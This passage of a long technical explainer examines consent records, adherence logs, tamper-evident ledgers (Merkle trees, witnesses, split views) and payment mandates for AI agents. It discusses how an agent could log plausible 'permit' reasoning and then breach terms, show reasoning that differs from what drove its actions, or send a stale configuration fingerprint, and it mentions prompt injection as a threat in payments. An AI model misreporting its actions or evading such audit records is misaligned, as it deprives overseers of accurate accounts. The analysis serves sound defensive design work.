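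Blocking works only for clauses that the hospital has attached to a service. If the hospital had forgotten to list delete-1 in the table, the laboratory's agent could have disputed the duty to delete and still used everything. ACAP also has no step for a counter-offer, so the hospital has to publish new terms if it wants to meet the objection.

Each chain of consent records covers one caller and one callee, so the laboratory's acceptance doesn't bind the contractor. If the contractor's agent queries the hospital directly, it has to go through the handshake itself. If it gets its data from the laboratory, the laboratory needs its own terms for the contractor to accept. *ACAP Extensions*, a page on the project's website, describes an optional record that traces consent across several agents.

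None of this requires changing A2A or MCP, because both support extensions. Kadaboina proposes a lighter version for MCP, which he expects organisations to use mostly with their own tools.

### Renewing an acceptance

Suppose the hospital agrees that the contractor may see patient rows. It publishes version 2.2.0, which retires share-1 and adds share-2: "do not pass patient rows to anyone except an approved contractor". The laboratory's agent finds the new version when it next reads the agent card. It looks for clauses marked as new, finds share-2, and sends a second consent record, this time with the decision "accepted". The new record points to the old one, which stays in the chain, so an auditor can see which terms the laboratory had accepted on any given day.

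The laboratory's agent would learn of a change late if it rarely read the card. Kadaboina therefore recommends that callees also send notices to agents with long-running tasks. He leaves open whether a task already running should get a grace period.

The laboratory's agent must also renew its acceptance when its configuration changes. The fingerprint in the record is a hash of the model's name, the list of tools and the settings that affect how the agent reads a clause, such as its standing instructions. If the laboratory switches to another model, the fingerprint changes and the new model must evaluate every clause again. This is a sensible requirement, because otherwise one model could act on a term that a different model had accepted.

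However, correcting a typo in the instructions changes the fingerprint, even though it would hardly affect how the agent understands "patient rows". Kadaboina acknowledges this and suggests that a later version could separate important changes from trivial ones. The fingerprint also identifies the model only by name, so it stays the same if the developer updates the model without renaming it.

A change of principal requires a new acceptance. If a drug company took over the study from the laboratory, the company's agent would have to accept the terms on the company's behalf. Restarting the laboratory's agent doesn't require a new acceptance, because the chain belongs to an identifier tied to the organisation and a new copy of the agent inherits it.

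The "valid until" field specifies which changes end an acceptance. These can be a new policy version, a change in the caller's configuration, or either. Kadaboina suggests the strictest setting for financial services and "new policy version" for agents that do low-stakes work. Under the looser setting, the laboratory could apparently replace its model without renewing anything. This seems to conflict with a rule he claims to have verified, that no service call occurs after the fingerprint changes.

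If every revision leads to a prompt, principals will soon click through without reading. To prevent this, *ACAP Extensions* proposes a supervising agent that approves some revisions automatically, reviews others itself and sends the rest to a person. The consent record includes how the agent classified each revision, so an auditor can see who let a change through. The remaining human approvals become somewhat more meaningful, but the laboratory now depends on another agent's judgement of what its director needs to see.

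Another add-on lets principals rate how much they care about each use of each kind of data. The laboratory might rate third-party sharing of health data "high". Any combination left blank counts as "low", which is risky for a principal who never fills in the table. A further add-on sets minimum levels that neither agent could lower, based on laws such as HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The software can store these levels, but nobody has yet worked out what they should be for each law, because this requires legal review. All the add-ons are reference implementations, meaning sample code for others to build on.

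### Proof of acceptance and proof of adherence

A consent record, which Kadaboina calls *proof of acceptance*, links a party to a particular version of the terms at a particular time. To show whether the party then followed the terms, he proposes a separate record for each action, *proof of adherence*, which shows which clause the agent considered and why it went ahead or stopped.

The adherence event in step 5 is meant to provide this proof. It refers to the consent record and to the previous event, and it contains the attempted action, the clause, a decision and a short explanation. The possible decisions are "permit", "deny" and "escalate". If the laboratory's agent is about to export rows, its event might contain:

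- action: export patient rows
- clause: share-2
- decision: permit
- reasoning: "The contractor is on the hospital's approved list, so section 3.4 allows this."

An auditor who disagrees with the export could follow the links from this event to the consent record, and from there to the exact wording of section 3.4. An ordinary server log would show only that the export took place.

The hospital chooses between two ways of using these events. In local mode, the laboratory's agent makes the decision and the hospital's agent stores it. In delegated mode, the laboratory's agent must wait while the hospital's agent evaluates the event and decides whether to veto the action. Delegated mode suits patient data better because the hospital is responsible for that data, but the hospital's agent still has to rely largely on what the laboratory's agent reports about its own actions.

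### What the tests cover

Kadaboina tested the logic of the protocol with a model checker, a program that takes a simplified description of a system and works through every state it can reach. He checked seven safety properties (things that must never go wrong) and two liveness properties (things that must eventually happen):

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| S1 | No service call unless the chain contains an accepted or conditional record |
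| S2 | Neither chain ever loses an entry |
| S3 | Every adherence event refers to an existing consent record |
| S4 | Before a service call, there is at least one "permit" on an undisputed clause |
| S5 | A disputed clause always leads to "deny" or "escalate" |
| S6 | No event gives a "permit" under a disputed clause |
| S7 | No service call if the caller's fingerprint has changed since the record |
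| L1 | An outdated acceptance eventually leads to a new consent record |
| L2 | A change in the caller's configuration eventually leads to renewal |

The checker found no violations. It covered one caller and one callee, up to three new policy versions, two configuration changes and four adherence events per acceptance. The search was exhaustive within those limits, but it does not prove that larger cases are free of violations, as Kadaboina acknowledges. He considers the limits realistic, which is doubtful for the adherence events, since a laboratory's agent could easily make four queries in a minute. The check is still useful because mistakes in a design often show up in small cases.

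Some of the properties are also weaker than they sound. S5 and S6 are the same requirement, because "permit" is the only decision besides "deny" and "escalate". S1, as worded, requires only an acceptance somewhere in the chain. If the laboratory accepted version 2.1.0 and rejected version 2.2.0, a later service call would still satisfy S1, though other rules in the design may prevent that call.

The library comes with 35 tests of how the records fit together, and Kadaboina measured its speed on a laptop. Hashing a policy with ten clauses took 19 microseconds (millionths of a second), and hashing one with 200 clauses took 278. Checking a chain of 20 consent records took 373 microseconds, and checking 1,000 adherence events took 265. A typical call between agents over the internet takes 20 to 100 milliseconds, so he concludes that ACAP adds well under 1%. Checking the 20-record chain would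 add nearly 2% to the fastest of these calls, though few users would notice.

These figures leave out the time to send records over the network, which will usually be much longer. In delegated mode, every service call waits for an extra round trip, so a short call could take about twice as long. The figures also leave out signature checks, which the library doesn't perform yet. Kadaboina expects these to add tens of microseconds per record.

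The remaining evidence is a single demonstration with two agents, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. One offered data analysis, and the other called it to get a marketing report. The policy limited how long the caller could keep session data and prohibited combining data to profile people's behaviour or passing data to third parties. The calling agent declared that it would not profile individual customers, and Gemini marked all three clauses as understood and undisputed. The agent then attempted a call with "behavioural profiling" as its stated purpose, which the adherence check denied before it reached the service. A second call, for "statistical analysis", went through and returned a summary.

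This shows that the software works with A2A as it stands. It is much weaker evidence that agents can understand and follow terms. Kadaboina reports that Gemini ran three times during the handshake and once to carry out the permitted analysis, so the two adherence decisions didn't come from the model. Apparently, ordinary code compared the caller's stated purpose with the purpose the clause prohibited. The first call failed because the caller said it was profiling people, and the same call labeled "statistical analysis" would presumably have passed. The demonstration also didn't test a disputed clause or a renewed acceptance.

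A language model that reads the same policy twice can produce two different records, so Kadaboina recommends that deployed agents read clauses in a way that gives the same result each time. They could apply fixed rules, reuse a language model's saved answers, or run a model with restricted output and fixed randomness. Kadaboina argues for ACAP on the grounds that agents, unlike people, can read and think about every clause before each action. Fixed rules would weaken that argument, because "understood" in a record would mean only that the program had a rule for that clause.

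### Whether adherence events prove compliance

In a table comparing the two kinds of proof, Kadaboina says that proof of adherence proves both agreement and compliance. Elsewhere he defines it more narrowly, as proof that the agent evaluated the relevant clause before acting. Even the narrower claim is too strong, because the calling agent itself writes the event.

Suppose the laboratory's agent logs "permit: the rows are for the approved study and will go only to the approved contractor". The hospital's agent sends the rows, and the laboratory then sells them to an insurer. The adherence event is complete, properly linked and perhaps signed, but the laboratory has broken the terms. The event came before the sale, so it could record only what the agent said it would do.

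The sale might leave no trace in ACAP. The protocol requires an event for every attempted action, but the laboratory already has the rows and can sell them without calling the hospital's agent. The hospital can refuse a query that arrives without an adherence event, but it can't detect a missing event for an action on the laboratory's computers. It also can't detect a failure to comply with delete-1, because if the laboratory never deletes the results, it makes no request that the hospital could check.

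Some of the problem remains even if the laboratory is honest. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft on keeping records of agents' conversations, warns that the reasoning an agent displays may differ from the reasoning that produced its actions. A language model could export the rows for one reason and write down another that fits the clause better. The auditor would then read an explanation that had little to do with the decision, even though the model hadn't lied in the ordinary sense.

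Kadaboina acknowledges much of this. He assumes that callers fill in their records in good faith, and he points out that a malicious agent could mark a prohibition as understood and then violate it. The configuration fingerprint has the same weakness, because the hospital's agent cannot check it. The laboratory could change its model and keep sending the old fingerprint. S7 would still hold in the checker's simplified version of the system, where the fingerprint always changes with the configuration.

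*ERC-8356*, a proposal for recording consent to data use on Ethereum, has a similar problem. A grant can set a maximum number of uses, but only the party that received the grant, or its agent, reports each use. If it reports none, its permission is in effect unlimited. The proposal's discussion page describes the limit as binding "contractually, not cryptographically". Mih (2026), in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, separates an attempted action from its observed result, which avoids treating a plan as an outcome, but somebody independent would still have to observe the result.

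Kadaboina replies that even a false entry makes liability clearer. He concedes that a false entry is worse than none in one respect, since it creates false evidence. But if the laboratory's agent recorded that it understood the ban on sharing and then shared the rows, the laboratory will find it hard to claim that it didn't know the rule. He thinks this is easier to pursue in law than a silent breach of terms that somebody clicked through. He also argues that it is fair to compare consent records with today's situation, where there is usually no record, rather than with perfect enforcement.

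This is a reasonable defence of the consent record but a weaker one of the adherence events. The record helps the hospital show what the laboratory had agreed to, but only once the hospital has discovered the sale, and ACAP doesn't help with that. Until then, a long series of well-argued "permit" entries may make the laboratory look more careful than it is. If the agent misread the clause, its written reasoning could also support a defence of honest error, which is not the bad faith Kadaboina has in mind.

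The argument about liability also depends on showing that the laboratory's agent wrote the record. ACAP treats the callee's copy of the chain as authoritative, so the hospital holds the main evidence against the laboratory. The consent record in the demonstration's audit report has an empty signature field. If a record is unsigned, the laboratory could say that the hospital made it up, and the hospital would have little evidence to refute this. Signatures would largely solve this problem, and both sides should keep copies. They could also anchor the records in an outside ledger, which would make it harder for them to rewrite the chain together.

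Kadaboina leaves several attacks for later work. A caller could word its declared purpose so that the model interprets the terms favourably, or reuse a consent record that belongs to another agent. A callee could attract callers with generous terms and then tighten them. He expects the first deployments to be inside a single organisation, where callers and callees already trust each other. The hospital and the laboratory are separate organisations with different interests, so they would need protection against these attacks before relying on ACAP.

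## Ledgers: making records hard to alter, hide or deny

ACAP leaves the hospital holding the main evidence against the laboratory, so the laboratory has to trust the hospital not to edit it. A ledger is meant to remove the need for that trust. Engineers build one in layers, which are easiest to follow on a small log. The company that runs the GPU pool keeps this one:

| Entry | Signed by | Content |
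|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital | The laboratory may query the patient dataset |
| 2 | Laboratory | Accepts the hospital's terms |
| 3 | Laboratory | The contractor may count patients |
| 4 | Hospital | Books 40 GPU-hours |
| 5 | Laboratory | Books 35 GPU-hours |
| 6 | Contractor | Books 25 GPU-hours |
| 7 | Hospital | Withdraws the permission in entry 1 |
| 8 | Hospital | Books 30 GPU-hours for tomorrow |

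### Signed entries and hash chains

The signatures stop the company from making up entries, because it doesn't have the other parties' secret keys. They also make it hard for the laboratory to deny entry 2. But the company could delete entry 7, the withdrawal, and every remaining signature would still be valid.

A *hash chain* makes such gaps visible. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, and its author signs the whole entry, including that hash. If entry 7 disappears, entry 8 contains a hash that matches nothing in the log, and the company can't repair entry 8 because the hospital signed it. But the company can delete entries 7 and 8 together, leaving the first six as a valid chain. Only someone who has kept the hash of entry 7 or 8 can then tell that anything is missing.

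A chain is weaker if one party signs all of it. Dembowski (2026), in *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes such a chain for the actions of a single agent. The proposal, also called AgentLedger, is an individual Internet-Draft and not an adopted standard, and it expires on 22 October 2026 unless he renews it. It works like this:

1. Before each action, a "policy gate" (software outside the agent, if possible) checks the action against a set of rules.
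2. If the gate denies the action, it stores a signed "denied" receipt before the agent gets an error.
3. If the gate allows the action, the agent goes ahead. The software then adds a hash of the result to the receipt, signs it with the agent's key and stores it.

Every receipt contains the hash of the previous receipt and should contain the hash of the rules in force. When the laboratory's agent hands work to the contractor's agent, the laboratory's receipt can point to a particular receipt in the contractor's chain, which a verifier can look up and check.

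Dembowski claims that neither the agent nor its operator can change or delete a record without detection. His section on security contradicts this, because anyone who holds the agent's key and can write to the file can rebuild the whole chain and sign it again. Detecting this requires someone outside to hold a hash of the original. He suggests publishing hashes in an external log or on a public blockchain, or having a separate service sign each receipt as well. He also claims that if there is no "denied" receipt, nobody consulted the rules, but the rules may have allowed the action.

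### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

To check one entry against the end of a hash chain, an agent has to work through all the entries in between. A *Merkle tree* makes this much faster. Its best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Laurie, Langley and Kasper designed it (*Certificate Transparency*, 2013) so that website owners could find out if someone had issued a false certificate for their site. It now covers billions of certificates and, unlike most of the agent proposals, has long been tested in practice.

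The tree for the eight entries looks like this:

```
                  root
              /          \
         H1234            H5678
         /   \            /   \
      H12     H34      H56     H78
      / \     / \      / \     / \
     H1 H2   H3 H4    H5 H6   H7 H8
```

H1 is the hash of entry 1, H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 joined, and so on up to the root. Changing a single character in any entry changes the root.

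The hospital can now prove to the contractor's agent that the withdrawal is in the log. It sends entry 7 and three hashes: H8, H56 and H1234. This is an *inclusion proof*, and the contractor's agent checks it as follows:

1. It hashes entry 7 to get H7.
2. It joins H7 and H8 and hashes them to get H78.
3. It joins H56 and H78 and hashes them to get H5678.
4. It joins H1234 and H5678, hashes them and compares the result with the root.

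If they match, entry 7 is in the tree. The contractor's agent has learned nothing about the other seven entries except some hashes.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In *Right to History*, a preprint on a system that logs an agent's actions on its user's own computer, Zhang (2026) measured a proof of 448 bytes for 10,000 entries. That is 14 hashes, as expected for a log with between 8,193 and 16,384 entries.

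Before hashing, Certificate Transparency puts a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, someone could join H7 and H8, present the result as an entry and "prove" that it was in the log.

### Tree heads and consistency proofs

An inclusion proof is useless if the root is wrong, so the log's operator regularly signs a *tree head*, which contains the number of entries, the time and the root. The operator can't later deny having published that root.

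New entries have to wait for the next tree head. In Certificate Transparency, the submitter immediately gets a signed receipt that commits the operator to adding the entry within a fixed time. If the entry isn't in the tree by then, the receipt is evidence against the operator.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. If the laboratory's agent last looked when there were six entries, it has a signed head whose root is the hash of H1234 and H56. Now there are eight entries, and the operator sends H1234, H56 and H78. The agent does two calculations:

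- The hash of H1234 and H56 should equal the old root.
- The hash of H56 and H78, joined to H1234 and hashed again, should equal the new root.

If both match, nobody has touched the first six entries. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

### Two versions of the same log

All these checks can succeed while two agents see different histories. The company that keeps the log charges for GPU-hours, so it would prefer the laboratory to carry on working after the hospital withdraws its consent. After entry 6, it starts to keep two versions:

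| Entry | Version for the hospital | Version for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | As above | As above |
| 7 | Hospital withdraws the permission | Laboratory books 20 GPU-hours for tomorrow |
| 8 | Hospital books 30 GPU-hours for tomorrow | Contractor books 10 GPU-hours for tomorrow |

This is a *split view*. The company signs a tree head for each version. The hospital gets a valid inclusion proof for its withdrawal and assumes the laboratory has seen the withdrawal too. The laboratory gets a valid consistency proof and sees no withdrawal, so it continues to analyse the data it already has.

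If the two agents compare tree heads, they find the fraud at once, because both heads cover eight entries but have different roots. An honest log can't produce such a pair, and anyone with the company's public key can confirm that the company signed both. If the laboratory's head covers only seven entries, the agents can ask for a consistency proof between the two heads, which the company can't provide. The company also can't quietly merge the versions later, because their roots will never match again.

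But somebody has to compare the tree heads. In 2013, Laurie and colleagues wrote that Merkle trees avoid the need to trust logs blindly. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the revised specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, instead tells users to treat each log as a trusted third party, because that document doesn't define a way for them to exchange tree heads.

The problem is easier for agents that already exchange messages. The hospital's and the laboratory's agents could attach their latest tree head to every message with almost no overhead. But the laboratory may have no reason to contact the hospital again once it has the data.

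### Witnesses and the Agent Record draft

A *witness* is an independent party that regularly checks the log and countersigns its tree heads. If the hospital and the laboratory both require the same witness's signature, the company has to show the witness both versions. Once the witness has signed a head from one version, it will refuse to sign one from the other, because no consistency proof connects them.

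IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026) applies this to AI agents. Like AgentLedger, it is an individual draft from an outside contributor, not an adopted standard. Each agent has a log of events, and a registry signs a tree head at regular intervals. The witness then does the following:

1. It fetches the latest tree head and checks the registry's signature.
2. It checks a consistency proof against the last head that it saw itself.
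3. It countersigns the new head.
4. It publishes the countersignature somewhere the registry can't write.

A witness that sees a log for the first time can't do step 2, so its countersignature shows only that the registry signed that head. A registry that has rewritten its log could exploit this by renaming the log, because the witness would then treat it as new. So a relying agent must not count such a countersignature as full confirmation.

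The relying agent also needs a public key from a source other than the record it is checking. A forger could invent an agent's entire history, sign it with a new key and supply that key with it, and every signature would pass. The draft therefore defines four possible results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Witnessed | All proofs pass, and a witness the relying agent chose has confirmed continuity |
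| Consistent but unwitnessed | All proofs pass with a registry key from a separate source, but there is no such confirmation |
| Unanchored | All proofs pass, but every key came with the record |
| Diverged | A proof fails, a key is wrong, or a witness refused the head |

One registry runs the system for more than 600 agents and issues a new tree head every five minutes. There is little evidence so far that the system is secure. Nobody has independently rebuilt the checking software from the draft. Within a day, two outside reviewers found two places where the original software trusted a key that came with the record. A later internal check found that the way the software divided large numbers let someone forge proofs for logs with more than about 4.3 billion entries. The project has published and fixed these mistakes, which were in one program and not in Merkle trees, but an agent that relies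 on a proof also relies on the software that checks it.

The draft covers agents' identities, histories and stored memories. It has entries for withdrawing a key or retracting a statement about another agent, but none for granting consent, so the hospital and the laboratory would have to agree on a format for that themselves.

### Proving that no withdrawal followed

An ordinary append-only log makes it easy to prove that the hospital gave consent, but much harder to prove that it didn't withdraw it. The inclusion proof for the consent in entry 1 is still correct after the withdrawal is added as entry 7. The laboratory's agent could show that proof to the contractor's agent without saying anything false, and the contractor's agent would not learn of the withdrawal.

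The contractor's agent could read every entry after the first. Certificate Transparency relies on this method, with "monitors" that fetch all new entries and look for suspicious ones. This works for eight entries, but it is slow for a million, and it lets the contractor read everyone else's entries.

A *sparse Merkle tree* allows a short proof that something is absent. It has a fixed place for every grant that could exist, and each place stays empty unless its grant is withdrawn. In a tree with eight places, numbered 0 to 7, the withdrawn grants might be at places 2 and 5. To prove that the grant at place 6 has not been withdrawn, the operator sends three hashes: one for place 7, one for places 4 and 5 together, and one for places 0 to 3. The contractor's agent starts with the value for "empty" at place 6 and combines it with these hashes, as in an inclusion proof. If the result matches the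 signed root, place 6 is empty.

A real tree might have 2 to the power of 256 places, and the hash of a grant's identifier determines the grant's place. No computer could store that many, but empty branches of the same height all have the same hash, so the software calculates that hash once for each height and stores only the branches with something in them. With a million withdrawals, a typical proof contains about 20 hashes that the relying agent can't work out for itself, roughly as many as in an inclusion proof.

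A simpler alternative is to keep a list of withdrawn grants in numerical order. If the list goes straight from grant 5 to grant 9, grant 7 isn't on it. But someone has to check that the operator has sorted the list correctly.

Places for grants that never existed are also empty, so the laboratory needs an inclusion proof to show that the hospital gave consent, as well as an absence proof for the withdrawal. The operator could enter a withdrawal on Wednesday and remove it on Thursday, and Thursday's root alone wouldn't reveal the removal. To prevent this, the operator can also put all withdrawals in an append-only log, and monitors can check that each new root of the sparse tree follows from that log.

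An absence proof can go out of date, just as a signed grant can, so the contractor's agent also has to check the time in the tree head and reject any proof that is too old. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that checks its spending limit only once, at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days. During the negotiation, its principal cuts the limit from $20,000 to $10,000, and the agent closes a deal above the new limit.

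Even an honest log has some delay. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a false certificate can stay invisible for up to twice the time limit for adding entries, because the operator may also hand out a tree head as old as that limit. If the limit were an hour, a withdrawal could stay invisible for two hours.

A dishonest operator could also put a new date on an old root, and witnesses don't automatically prevent this. In the IETF draft on the Agent Record, a witness signs the log's size and root but not the time, so it seems a registry could sign Tuesday's root again on Friday and attach the witness's old countersignature. The contractor's agent would be safer if it asked the witness for the latest head it had seen. Designers can also limit the damage with short expiry times and lists of current permissions.

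### Who can interfere with which ledger

A log can be kept by one party or by many, and the choice determines who could cheat:

| | Who can rewrite entries | Who can leave entries out | Who can delay entries | Who can read entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log kept by one party | The keeper, unless someone outside has a copy of the hashes | The keeper | The keeper | Anyone the keeper allows |
| Witnessed transparency log | The operator, but witnesses will detect it unless they collude | The operator, though breaking a signed receipt leaves evidence | The operator, up to the time limit | Usually everyone |
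| Permissioned ledger | Enough members acting together | Enough members acting together, or whoever admits entries | The same | Members, as the rules allow |
| Public blockchain | Someone who controls most of the computing power or stake | Each block's producer, but the next producer can add the entry | Block producers, and congestion | Everyone |

In a *permissioned ledger*, an authority decides who may take part, and the members' computers agree on each new entry. Anyone can take part in a public blockchain such as Bitcoin or Ethereum.

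The first row also covers Zhang's system, which uses the same kind of Merkle tree as Certificate Transparency and stops an agent from tampering with the record of its own actions. But the computer's owner can stop the program, edit the database and build a new tree, and Zhang acknowledges that the system doesn't defend against this. The laboratory can use the system to supervise its own agent, but the hospital can't treat the laboratory's log as independent evidence.

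When several parties control a ledger, any of them may be able to block an entry. *A signed handshake* (Lokanath, 2026) proposes a blockchain on which each agent is a node and everyone must agree before an entry counts. Lokanath developed the idea as a patent, so he has some stake in it. In his example, a hotel agrees to $200 a night and later charges $250. A signed record of the conversation would help the guest. But if withdrawing consent also required everyone's agreement, the laboratory could stop the hospital from withdrawing simply by not agreeing. A withdrawal should need only the signature of the party that gave the consent.

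For three organisations that know one another, a witnessed log seems the best fit. It gives them one agreed order of entries and needs neither a cryptocurrency nor a voting procedure. They would have to restrict who can read it, though, because Certificate Transparency requires operators to let anyone fetch entries. Even without the patient data, a public log would show competitors which laboratories the hospital works with. The operator also decides which of two simultaneous bookings comes first. A permissioned ledger makes more sense if the parties can't agree on an operator.

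The operator of a witnessed log could still refuse to accept the hospital's withdrawal or to give a receipt for it, leaving the hospital with no signed evidence to support a complaint. The hospital should therefore also send the withdrawal directly to the laboratory, and perhaps to a second log.

### What no ledger fixes

A ledger makes false entries as hard to alter as true ones. Similarly, the Agent Record draft points out that a matching hash for an agent's stored memory shows that the content hasn't changed since the agent recorded it, but not that it was ever true.

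A ledger also can't show actions that nobody entered. Zhang's system reduces this problem by making an agent's actions pass through the program that records them. But that works only on computers the program controls, and the laboratory decides what runs on its own computers.

Collusion before a record is entered is just as hard to detect. If the laboratory and the contractor falsely confirm each other's deletions, a witness will still countersign the tree head, because the witness checks only that the log has kept its earlier entries.

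A ledger makes it harder to lie about dates. If two parties invent a series of weekly deletion reports in December and claim that they wrote them in autumn, the tree heads will show that all the reports entered the log in December. To make the dates match the log, they would have had to start logging false reports in autumn.

For agents from different organisations, Reid and colleagues recommend combining a shared way to link each agent to its principal, a shared log in which participants can detect changes, and records that each participant signs for its own agents' actions. They state that a signature on such a record proves only that the participant has committed itself to the record's accuracy, not that the action happened. They wrote this framework at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026. It is an analysis of risks and controls that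 they haven't tested as a system.

Signed records are still useful when the participants' interests differ. If the laboratory signs a record that it sent the contractor 200 patient rows and the contractor signs one that it received 5,000, at least one record is wrong, and an investigator knows where to start. If both records give 200, the parties are either telling the truth or have agreed on a false number.

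### Permanent entries and the right to erasure

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances and requires organisations to delete data they no longer need. A ledger that nobody can delete from conflicts with both rules. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, adopted its final guidance on this, *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). Under the guidelines, an organisation can't excuse a GDPR breach by saying that deletion is technically impossible, and it may have to delete the whole blockchain if nobody planned for deletion.

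The permissions that the hospital and the laboratory give each other need not contain much personal data. Personal data becomes a problem if the hospital also logs each patient's consent or the name of the doctor who approved a query. A public key is also personal data if someone could reasonably use it to identify a person.

The EDPB advises against putting personal data on a blockchain at all, and suggests ways to reduce the risk if an organisation has to:

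- **Encryption:** The hospital stores encrypted data on the ledger and destroys the key when it has to erase them. The encrypted data still count as personal data, and somebody may break the encryption one day.
- **Keyed hashes:** The hospital keeps the data and a secret key on its own computers, and puts only a hash made from both on the ledger. Once it deletes the key, nobody should be able to link the hash to the patient.
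- **Hash commitments:** The hospital publishes a value that fixes the data without revealing them. If the method hides the data perfectly, the value is useless once the hospital has deleted the data and the information needed to check them.

An ordinary hash usually isn't enough to hide a patient's number. If the numbers have nine digits, there are only a billion possibilities, and a computer can hash them all within minutes to see which one matches. Including a secret key in the hash prevents this, because an outsider would have to guess the key as well.

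Merkle trees work well with keyed hashes because the hash can stay in the tree after the hospital has deleted the data. The other entries' inclusion proofs stay valid, and witnesses don't have to do anything because they use only the tree heads. If the entries themselves contained personal data, it would survive in every copy of a blockchain, or of a log that monitors have copied in full.

After a public consultation, the EDPB (2026) kept the guidelines' preference for permissioned blockchains over public ones, because permissioned blockchains make it easier to determine who is responsible for what. The guidelines aren't written for a log that a single organisation controls for its own use, though the GDPR still applies to any personal data in such a log.

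Erasure also removes evidence the hospital may need. If a patient asks it to erase her data and it deletes her consent form and the secret key, the hash left on the ledger no longer shows that she consented. If she later claims that the hospital shared her records without permission, the hospital can't use the ledger to prove otherwise. No ledger can avoid this problem, so the hospital has to decide in advance how long it may lawfully keep the form as evidence.

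## Signed mandates in agent payments

Consent records for agents are closest to everyday use in shopping, because banks and card networks already have to decide whether a customer permitted a payment. Their systems are built for a person clicking "buy" on a website. If an agent does the buying, the charge alone doesn't show what its user asked for.

The proposed remedy is a *mandate*, a signed record of what a person allows an agent to buy. The shop and the payment companies rely on this record.

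Suppose a researcher at the laboratory asks her own shopping agent to book a trip for under $3,000. The agent buys a non-refundable fare for $2,900. A week later her plans change, the airline refuses a refund, and she says she never agreed to a non-refundable fare.

### How AP2 works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles:

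- the shopping agent, which finds the fare and buys it
- the merchant, here the airline
- the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which releases the means of payment
- the merchant's payment processor, which handles the charge
- the *trusted surface*, the screen on which the researcher reads and approves a mandate

One company can play several roles, but the trusted surface must not use a language model. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains hidden instructions. The protocol therefore treats every model as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to perform all the checks.

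There are two kinds of mandate:

| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | The purchase | The payment for it |
| Binds | A hash of the offer that the airline signed | The same hash, the payee, the amount and the means of payment |
| Checked by | The airline | The wallet, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |

Older descriptions mention three mandates, called intent, cart and payment. FARIGATE, which makes software for checking mandates, points out that version 0.2 no longer works that way.

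If the researcher is present, the purchase goes like this:

1. The airline signs an offer that describes the fare, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The researcher approves them, for example with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
4. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase only.
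5. The airline checks the Checkout Mandate against its own offer, and the processor checks the Payment Mandate.
6. The airline and the processor each return a signed receipt.

A user who will be away when her agent finds a fare approves *open* mandates in advance, which contain limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a fare, it signs *closed* mandates for that fare with its own key and presents both sets. The airline and the payment companies then check that the closed mandates stay within the limits.

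AP2 defines limits on merchants, items, amount, total budget, means of payment, dates and number of payments, among other things, but none on refunds. The documentation is also still rough in places. It defines the maximum amount in whole cents, but one example gives it as 100.50, so two companies could interpret the same limit as amounts that differ by a factor of 100.

The researcher's approval can be signed in two ways. In one, the trusted surface signs with a credential that an outside issuer has given her. In the other, the company that provides the agent gets her approval on its own screen and signs for her, without using her key. The second way is simpler, but the evidence of her consent then comes from a company that may be to blame for the purchase.

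A dishonest agent might also use one open mandate twice, to buy a $2,900 fare on Monday and another on Tuesday. AP2 forbids this unless the agent has received a signed rejection of the first attempt, and ordinary code in the shopping agent is supposed to enforce the rule. Wallets and card networks may refuse the second payment, but they don't have to.

AP2 doesn't yet cover one agent passing a mandate to another, as in the handover from the laboratory to the contractor. It also works only inside a shopping protocol. The Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) requires a merchant to refuse a purchase without a Checkout Mandate only if the merchant and the agent's platform both declare support for AP2.

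### Showing each party only what it needs

An open mandate could reveal a lot about the researcher, such as every airline she would consider. *Selective disclosure* hides what a particular recipient doesn't need:

1. For each airline on her list, the software adds a random string to the airline's details and hashes the two together.
2. The signed mandate contains only these hashes.
3. When the agent buys from one airline, it sends the mandate along with that airline's details and random string.
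4. The airline hashes them and looks for the result in the mandate.

The airline learns that it is on the list but can't read the other entries. The random strings stop the airline from guessing those entries, just as a secret key protects patient numbers on a ledger. The trusted surface can also add fake hashes to hide the length of the list. The agent can't get around the list by hiding every entry, because a merchant must reject a list with no visible entries.

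AP2 also keeps the two mandates separate. The airline needs the flight details, and the wallet needs only the payee, the amount and the means of payment. Both mandates contain the hash of the same offer, so an investigator can match them later.

### Verifiable Intent

In March 2026, Mastercard released a related specification that it had developed with Google. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* is a draft, version 0.1, for producing evidence that an agent stayed within what a person had allowed. It links the person's identity, her instruction and the agent's action in three layers. The Legal Context Protocol's *Mastercard Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent*, a guide by a separate project, describes them as follows:

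| Layer | Signed by | Content | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The card issuer | Links the person to her card | About a year |
| Intent | The person | Limits on amount, type of merchant, time and place | About 15 minutes if she is present, 24 hours to 30 days if she is away |
| Action | The agent, only if she is away | What the agent did | About 5 minutes |

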